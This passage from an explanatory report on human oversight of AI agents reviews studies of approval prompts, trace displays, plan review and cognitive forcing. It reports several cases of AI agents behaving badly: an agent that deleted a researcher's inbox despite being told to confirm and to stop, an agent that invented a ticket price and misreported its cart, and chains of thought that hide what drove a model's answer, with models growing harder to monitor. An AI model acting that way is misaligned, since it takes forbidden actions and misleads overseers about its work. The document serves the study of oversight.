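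The low overall figure is hard to dismiss, although the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. The decline is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. People who click quickly might reach 50 prompts sooner, so the late group could include more people who were careless from the start. Without a false-alarm rate for the testers, it is also impossible to tell whether the late group had become worse at recognising danger, needed more evidence before treating a command as dangerous, or had stopped reading. Anthropic used these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in finding that people did poorly.

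That change will make acceptance rates less useful. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so a session that runs without approvals no longer indicates that the user chose to run it that way. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user at least once.

### Studies that follow people over time

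Few studies of AI assistants follow the same people for more than one session, and those from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure use or opinion. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed members of an academic institute three times in about six months. By the third survey, all respondents used ChatGPT and 95.7% used it daily. The researchers measured perceived oversight by asking people how confident they were that they could verify ChatGPT's solutions.

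*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, using conversations from the start, middle and end of a month. People's agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Their questioning of it rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, then fell to 15.6% by the fourth, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Without knowing which of the AI's statements were wrong, nobody can tell whether the extra agreement was a mistake.

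*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) included wrong answers, but over three rounds rather than several weeks. By the end, about 15% more participants went straight to the AI for short videos, and 17% more for long ones. When the AI switched from helpful to deceptive answers, the share who checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. So some people responded to bad answers by checking more, even as participants overall increasingly went straight to the AI.

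The most suggestive record of checking as it declines comes from one person. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied the review of AI-made product adverts, which often get details of the product wrong. Two reviewers each went through 60 adverts scene by scene, without seeing the problems that AI models had flagged:

| | First 20 adverts | Middle 20 | Last 20 |
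|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2: scenes with the product marked wrong | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Reviewer 2: median minutes per advert | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Reviewer 1: scenes with the product marked wrong | 31% | 37% | 30% |

The later adverts didn't obviously have fewer problems. An earlier round of reviewers, who could see the AI's flags, had marked 56%, 54% and 62% of scenes in the same three batches. Reviewer 2 also took part in that round and marked a fairly steady 61%, 50% and 59%. The flags may have kept this reviewer alert, or the reviewer may simply have found them easy to accept.

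Agarwaal and colleagues describe the pattern as fading attention, but they added the analysis after seeing the results. They also had no answer key for these adverts, so some of the missing marks could have been false alarms. Reviewer 2 had seen all the adverts two weeks before and may have been bored with them. Reviewer 1 also sped up, from 4.3 to 2.5 minutes, but marked about as many scenes as before, so an employer judging by speed alone would have suspected both reviewers of losing attention.

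### A study that could settle it

None of this work measures how the analyst's catch rate changes over weeks of ordinary use, which is what her employer wants to know. A study could test this by recruiting 240 analysts who are about to start using an agent and following them for twelve weeks. Every four weeks, each analyst would review 150 of the agent's decisions, including three with errors planted by researchers. This 2% rate of planted errors is low enough for people to get used to the agent being right.

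The errors have to be equally hard in each period. Catch rates in the programming experiment varied widely between defects, so a study that happened to use the hard ones last would find a decline even if people were checking as carefully as before. To prevent this, researchers can pilot each error on people outside the study, then rotate the errors so that a third of the analysts meet a given error early, a third in the middle and a third late.

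Researchers should randomly assign half the participants to get the interface feature under test, such as a list of the definitions the agent chose. In a separate random assignment, half the participants should learn after each report whether it contained a planted error, and the other half should get no feedback, as in ordinary work. This makes four groups of 60.

A group of 60 people, each given three errors per period, sees 180 errors per period. That is enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the group's catch rate from 60% to 45%, which requires about 170 errors. Testing whether the feature prevents such a fall requires about 340 errors per period on each side, because researchers have to compare the change in catch rate with the feature to the change without it. Combining the groups with and without feedback gives each side 360 errors, if the feature works equally well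 in both. These figures are rough because they treat each catch as independent of the others.

Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires knowing which untampered decisions were correct, so experts should audit a random sample of them. The audit would also show how often the agent makes mistakes on its own. If the maker updates the agent in week six, a drop in the number of errors people catch might result from the new version rather than from less careful checking. Another group that starts in week nine would show how many errors newcomers catch with the same version and workload.

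Researchers also have to track analysts who stop using the agent, since the most suspicious may leave first. They have to tell everyone at the start that some work may contain planted errors, without giving the schedule. This warning will make people more careful for a while, which is another reason to run the study for twelve weeks. Before a board acts on the work, researchers have to withdraw any planted errors that analysts missed.

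### Telling fatigue, learning and a changed criterion apart

Suppose the analysts catch 77% of errors in the first four weeks and reject 11% of correct decisions. Here is how different changes would appear by the last four:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 77% | 11% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Weeks 9–12, if fatigue has set in | 64% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| … if they have learned the agent's weak points | 85% | 6% | 2.6 | 0.25 |
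| … if they need more convincing to object | 54% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| … if they have learned and also need more convincing | 77% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.55 |
| … if they leave half of the work unread | 39% | 5% | 1.3 | 0.95 |

Fatigue lowers *d′*, and the researchers can also identify it by its timing. If tiredness is the cause, people should catch fewer errors in the late afternoon than in the morning and recover the next day, so the researchers should plant errors at different hours.

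The rate of planted errors stays at 2% throughout, so a rise in *c* can't be a response to a better agent. The rise could still be reasonable if the analysts began by expecting far more errors than they found. In that case, *c* should stop near the best value for that error rate and the harm a miss would do, rather than go past it.

When learning is combined with a higher criterion, the analysts get better at spotting errors but also raise fewer objections, so their catch rate is 77% in both periods. A study that reported only catches would not show either change. If the analysts had kept their original criterion, their catch rate would have risen to 85%.

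The figures are most misleading when people leave work unread. If an analyst opens only every other report but checks those as well as ever, she will catch half as many errors and raise half as many false alarms. Her calculated *d′* will fall and her *c* will rise, as though she had become both less able and more trusting. Logs can show which reports she opened, and her catch rate among those would still be 77%. An employer who mistook the fall in *d′* for a loss of skill would send her for training, although the problem is that she leaves half the reports unopened.

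## Choosing how much of the assistant's reasoning to show

Suppose the meal-kit analyst does open the report and wants to check it. Her agent worked on it for an hour, and the agent's maker has to decide how much of that hour to put on her screen. The agent counted paused subscriptions as cancellations, and four common displays would treat that choice differently:

- A full trace contains every query the agent ran, including the line that counts pauses, somewhere among hundreds of steps.
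- A summary of steps has an entry such as "calculated monthly cancellation rates", which would look the same under any definition.
- Cited sources link the percentage to the database it came from.
- A list of requirements and assumptions can state outright that a pause counts as a cancellation, if whoever writes the list recognises that as an assumption.

All four make the agent easier to inspect. They improve oversight only if they help the analyst catch a larger share of errors without adding false alarms or taking as long as writing the report herself.

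### The dispute over explanations

Researchers argued about this before agents were common, when AI advisers typically gave one answer and a reason for it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

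Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations had been too much work to check. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help, because tracing a drawn route by eye is quicker than solving a hard maze from scratch. Explanations could reduce overreliance in this setting, by an amount that depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

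Fok and Weld reconciled the two results by arguing that an explanation helps only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. A drawn route does that, but a list of the words that made a review seem positive doesn't, because the reader still has to judge the review. They also argued that most decisions are hard to verify, whatever the explanation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) combine this argument with the maze result. They say that explanations help when people can verify the answer, and that people verify it only when doing so takes little enough effort.

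A more recent experiment fits that account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a fact-checking study in which people saw a claim, the AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. The explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants also had the underlying evidence, and their comments suggest that they often used it to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations.

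A link to the line of the query that defines cancellations, shown next to the company's own definition, may therefore help the analyst more than a paragraph on why the agent defined them as it did.

### Three studies of an agent that uses the web

An agent's trace is much longer than a one-line explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested ways of displaying traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses websites and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

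In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once and could follow the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Of the jobs that finished, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One person who ordered a pizza believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two.

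Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were long-winded or repetitive. Length wasn't the only problem, since one participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. All the participants used the same display, so the study can't show how many of the errors a shorter trace would have prevented.

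The next study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation display gave a short justification with links to screenshots of the evidence. The specification display listed the requirements for the answer, each checked or unchecked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, without showing the process. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answers were correct. The full trace remained available.

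| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display did best on both counts, but it took longest, and participants went back to the full trace more often with it than with the others. The comparison is also weak, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and participants used each display on different tasks. As in the programming experiment, some errors may have been much harder to catch than others, and the flowchart tasks may have contained the harder ones. For some tasks, replying that there was too little information to tell also counted as correct.

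A designer relying on participants' opinions would have chosen differently. On average, participants liked the full trace least, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking put it first.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. In the table, *g* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

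| | Ordinary trace | New display | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The averages reported for each kind of judgement imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) whether they saw the ordinary trace or the new display. They also imply that participants rejected two right answers (8%) with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

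The interval for the time saved includes zero, and over all tasks the saving was only 12 seconds. The rise in misplaced confidence is the largest of the three effects, but it rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and its interval only just excludes zero. The rise is still plausible because the researchers filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence.

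Two features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. Every task also had one answer the researchers counted as correct, so the study couldn't measure how well a list of assumptions helps with judgement calls. Three participants disagreed with an assumption and said they would have changed it for their own purposes, and the analyst needs to be prompted to make that kind of change.

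### Why a sensible process makes a wrong answer convincing

Six of the twelve people who compared the three short displays accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

Judging an answer by the plan behind it makes some sense, because a bad plan is a good sign that the answer is wrong. Some participants found errors by noticing a missing step. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly, so people can't infer much about the answer from a good plan. For example, a plan to look up the child's ticket price is sound even if the agent then makes up the price.

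To put numbers on this, suppose that one report in five contains a wrong figure. The agent's steps look sensible in 95% of the correct reports and 90% of the wrong ones. After seeing sensible steps, the analyst should put the chance of a wrong figure at

(0.2 × 0.90) ÷ (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

She has read the whole summary and learned almost nothing from it. If she instead makes a check that 95% of correct reports but only 5% of wrong ones would pass, and the report passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 1%. How much she learns depends on how much more often correct reports pass the check than wrong ones, not on how much she reads. As agents get better at planning, more of their remaining errors will be in execution and assumptions, so a sensible-looking plan will become even less informative.

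Evidence on the screen can persuade in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves. Another pointed out that an agent's citations lead the user to the sources the agent chose, when there may be many others on the web. The analyst can use a citation to confirm that a figure is in the database, but not to find out that another company database has a different figure.

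Among other things, participants wanted a record of the information the agent had looked for but not found and the options it had passed over. One participant ranked the specification display first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested unwarranted confidence.

### Which flaws people notice

People also spot some kinds of flaw better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases the researchers left the reasoning intact, and in the rest they removed a key step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

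| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing a key step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradictory | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The *d′* values use the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. People were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other two flaws, yet missing steps were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning the researchers examined from six AI models. This is a problem for short summaries, because they leave things out. The analyst would probably notice if her agent gave two different totals for March, but she is less likely to notice that it never said how it defined a cancellation.

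Participants who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (*r* = −0.29). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who like a conclusion examine the argument less carefully. But finding an error could also have led participants to disagree with the verdict, since they answered the question about errors first.

Confident wording also made people flag fewer errors. The researchers estimate that someone with a 50% chance of flagging an error under neutral wording would have about a 38% chance under confident wording. That estimate covers sound and flawed reasoning together, so confident wording may have made people less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling the two apart. Removing phrases such as "without doubt" from an assistant's explanations might therefore lead people to raise more objections, some of them mistaken.

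The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people check it. Lim and colleagues had 50 people evaluate the same AI model's reasoning in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. They planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning and left others correct to measure false alarms. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats led to more false alarms, and people trusted them highly and were less willing to check them.

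The problems in that study were short, averaging under four steps, and the researchers kept only those the model had solved correctly in all six formats. Plain steps may work less well for an hour of an agent's work, where participants in the Magentic-UI study found the list of steps overwhelming. Both studies give reason not to choose a display by asking users which one they like.

### When the reasoning shown isn't what produced the decision

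Even a careful reader can check only what the assistant displays. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how the model reached its decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers present preliminary evidence that the models leaned towards one answer and then argued for it.

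*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes other experiments in which researchers gave models irrelevant cues, such as reordering multiple-choice options or including the answer in the question as a hint. The models often changed their answers accordingly and wrote a plausible derivation that didn't mention the cue.

In the farm-programme trial, for example, the agent favoured measuring yield per hectare because of a coin flip and hidden instructions. Its arguments for that measure could all be sound, and an analyst could check each one, but reading them more carefully wouldn't have revealed why the agent favoured it.

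Users often can't read the full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that AI companies offer over running systems, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave developers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the original text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary written by a model, but for some of its models it showed neither by default. An analyst may therefore be reading a summary of an already incomplete account of the model's reasoning.

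Researchers have also become less confident that they can rely on the original text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request, which made it harder for them to hide things there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

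The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

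This work is mainly about catching agents that do something harmful, usually with another AI as the monitor. It doesn't measure how often ordinary business reports come with a misleading account of the reasoning behind them. How much a misleading account matters to the analyst also depends on the decision she is checking. She can find out whether a query counts pauses as cancellations by reading the query, without trusting the agent's reasoning. She can also check which files the agent changed and which web pages it opened, as long as the software records these directly and the display doesn't rely on the agent's description. The pizza order went wrong when a participant trusted the agent's description in the log over what the browser showed.

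A judgement call may leave no such record to check. If the agent attributes the cancellations to the price rise, the analyst can test its arguments against the data, but she can't assume that those arguments are why it reached that conclusion. She would learn more by seeing how strong a case it could make that the late deliveries were the cause.

### Whether people choose an adviser for its reasons

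If people picked assistants mainly for their conclusions, showing reasons might do little except make those conclusions more acceptable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 121 people weigh an assistant's conclusions and its reasons. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

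One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

- go, because being there shows that you care (matches her decision and her reasons)
- go, because it will strengthen your reputation (matches her decision only)
- stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (matches her reasons only)

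When asked which adviser they would consult about such a decision, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

This result supports only limited conclusions. Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so they split the choices of anyone who wanted to hear that option defended, and together they received 60%. When two advisers both recommended the favoured option, matching reasons made no detectable difference. No adviser recommended the other option for the other value's reasons, so it is unclear whether people liked hearing the opposite case in terms of their own values or simply wanted to hear the opposite case. The researchers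 also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that supposedly contradicted them.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for other tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering an apology, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred matching reasons alone, and no adviser was a clear favourite. The biggest change was in how often they wanted no adviser at all, which rose from 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them.

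The questions about consulting the assistant and letting it act covered the same six situations, so the difference between 12% and 38% is a fair sign that people are more reluctant to give up control than to take advice. But all of the choices were hypothetical. Participants weren't under the pressure of a real workload, such as 200 applications to get through by Friday, and they hadn't spent months watching the assistant do well.

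So people may be willing to hear an opposing case if it appeals to what they care about, which is encouraging for displays that show alternatives. The study didn't test whether hearing that case would change their minds or help them catch more mistakes. It also doesn't justify an employer treating the analyst's approval of an agent's reasons as permission for the agent to act on them.

### Picking a display

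The best-supported choice for the analyst's report is a short list of the agent's assumptions and the things it couldn't find, each linked to the query or source behind it, with the full trace also available. A tick should appear only where something other than the agent's own account has confirmed the result. This recommendation is based more on what each display can reveal than on measured gains, because none of the displays covered here has reliably helped people catch more of an agent's mistakes.

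| Display | What it reveals | What it hides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Individual actions, including small choices inside a query | Important choices, by burying them among routine steps; any reasoning the model didn't write down | Users caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and found the trace long-winded (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| Summary of steps | Gaps in the plan | Mistakes in carrying out a step; assumptions made along the way | Lowest rate of spotting wrong answers, 9 of 23, though on different tasks from the other displays (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); people prefer planned formats but find errors better in plain steps (Lim and colleagues) |
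| Cited sources | Whether a source supports a statement | Sources the agent didn't consult; choices that no source settles | Users judged 12 of 23 wrong answers correctly (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); evidence helped people see through misleading explanations (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) |
| Requirements and assumptions | Choices the user may dispute; information the agent couldn't find | Assumptions missing from the list; requirements wrongly marked as met | Highest rate, 15 of 23; added to the full trace, no more errors caught and more confidence in the misses (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
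| Written reasons for a decision | Contradictions, and arguments the user can test | Missing steps; influences the model doesn't mention | People flagged 69% of contradictions but 39% of missing steps (Park and colleagues); models sometimes argue for contradictory answers (Arcuschin and colleagues) |

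## Choosing when the person must decide

The meal-kit analyst can leave a list of assumptions unread. Software can do more by stopping for her to make a decision before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. Each stop takes her time, so it should have a reasonable chance of improving the outcome.

### Stating a view first

The software could require the analyst to type her own explanation before it shows her the agent's, which is the price rise. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the assistant's answer. If the two explanations differ, she knows what to check.

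*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

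| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but they didn't improve results overall. The averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%), which cancelled most of the gain. The three steps didn't differ detectably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

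Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them less on average, but this difference was reliable only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the group that benefited most. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings.

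People may change an answer they have already typed. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants diagnosed a medical case before hearing an AI's opinion. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. But they took 1.82 times as long to decide after a contradiction.

Asking first has failed if users mostly type "not sure", or if they abandon right and wrong answers equally often once the agent disagrees.

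### Reviewing the plan

The agent can also write out its planned steps and wait for the analyst to approve or edit them. She then makes one decision instead of hundreds, while changes are still easy to make, and she can settle definitions that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

Settling a choice in advance can change the result considerably. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that analysed the same medical evidence under two framings, and a harmful effect fitted their expectations in only one. Their conclusions under the two framings differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified which variables were measured after the exposure.

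People are worse at spotting flaws in a plan the agent has written. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday jobs, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed.

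Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. In every group, they were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted all six plans. They correctly withheld trust from the flawed plans in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the job and the group. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing helped with the currency job, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing made all three correct plans worse on average. Among people who couldn't correct individual actions, success on the alarm job fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan.

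Even with a perfect plan, a third of attempts (235 of 717) went wrong when the agent carried them out. Checking each action helped with the trip, for which the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, checking raised success on the trip from 6% to 23%. But across all six jobs, no group did reliably better than the others, and editing the plan and checking each action both made the work more demanding.

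The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and participants couldn't return to the plan once work had started. The success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The misplaced trust is more likely to carry over, because newer models write even more plausible plans.

The analyst's approval means little unless the plan states the definitions, data sources and exclusions the agent intends to use, as well as its steps. If she approves long plans within seconds, or her edits spoil good plans as often as they repair bad ones, the review isn't working. The software should also compare the finished work with the plan, since an agent can depart from what she approved.

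### Approving actions

While the assistant works, the software can show an approval prompt, a request for the person's permission before the assistant takes an action. If nobody can undo the action, as with emailing the report to the board, the prompt is the last chance to prevent a mistake.

The software itself has to enforce the pause for a person's decision, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

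Even if an agent asks before every action, its prompts may not contain what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is inside. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The analyst might let the agent copy customer records into a folder and later let it share that folder with a supplier, without realising that she has given away the records.

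The number of prompts matters too. Suppose the agent sends 200 a day, one of them for a bad action. Reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds and leads the analyst to stop a bad action 80% of the time. Assume that she has five minutes of careful attention a day to spend on prompts, which she spreads over them at random, and that she approves the rest unread. A filter that lets routine actions through could leave her with 10 prompts, including the bad one:

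| | 200 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to read them all | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Prompts she reads | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that she reads the bad one | 5% | 100% |
| Chance that she stops the bad action | 4% | 80% |

Even if the filter passed on only half of the bad actions, she would stop 40% of them. Under these assumptions, filtering improves protection whenever the filter passes on a larger share of bad actions than the share of prompts she would have read without it. For someone who reads all 200 prompts carefully, any filter that misses bad actions reduces protection, though it saves them more than an hour and a half a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that, beyond some point, more requests for approval make the outcome less safe.

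This conclusion depends on people running out of attention, and Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't always help. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions first. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

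| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven overreaching actions to people for approval. Those people blocked no more of them than the group asked to approve every action, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt compared with 8. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case reducing the number would do little to help people pay attention.

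People who set their own rules did worst because they rarely decided in advance what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the user's explicit approval. All three groups felt about equally in control.

Yan's definition of overreach is debatable in places. It includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved and many travellers would welcome. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with its own rules, so the comparison with that group isn't fully randomized.

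When an agent takes hundreds of steps a day, the evidence and the arithmetic favour prompting the user only for risky or irreversible actions. Each prompt should describe the action's effect and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, show whether the user can recover from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, so the software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as permission to stop asking.

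If people approve prompts faster than they could read them, they are getting too many prompts. Approval speed doesn't show whether a filter is missing dangerous actions, because nobody sees the actions it lets through, so the company has to check a random sample of them.

### Stopping when the assistant is unsure

An agent could instead stop when its confidence in a choice is low. This should direct the analyst's attention to likely errors, if the agent's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

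Asking the person to decide only when the model is unsure often misses the model's mistakes. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete" would apply to the right ones. In a simulation, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that such a rule should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes, and raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. One of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but people did no better with it than with an ordinary explanation.

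How much a choice changes the result is a better trigger for asking the person than how unsure the agent is. The analyst's agent might have no doubts about counting paused subscriptions as cancellations, and so never ask. If an audit finds most errors in work where the agent never stopped to ask, its uncertainty is a poor guide to when to ask.

### Listing the judgement calls

After the work, the agent can list the judgement calls it made, each with an alternative and the difference it would make. Suppose the analyst's report puts the rise in the cancellation rate at 4 percentage points. The list might look like this:

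| The agent's choice | Alternative | Result under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Count every paused subscription as a cancellation | Count only pauses longer than three months | Rise of 1 point |
| Compare with the same months last year | Compare with the previous quarter | Rise of 3.5 points |
| Leave out records with no cancellation date | Estimate the missing dates | Rise of 5 points |
| Blame the price rise | Blame the late deliveries | Same rise, different advice to the board |

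She can see at once that the treatment of pauses is worth her time and that the comparison period probably isn't. The agent has to rerun the analysis to fill in the last column. Changing one choice at a time can also miss combinations. The first three choices make 2³ = 8 versions of the rate, and this list covers only four, including the original.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) suggests that people need help thinking of alternatives to an agent's choices. It showed participants the choices an agent made in a data analysis alongside alternatives. Participants seldom thought of specific alternatives themselves, and five said that seeing some gave them more agency. But they used the alternatives in different ways. Seven sensibly treated the spread of results as a sign of greater uncertainty. Five settled on the middle result, which is no safer if most of the analyses share a bad definition. One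 chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs.

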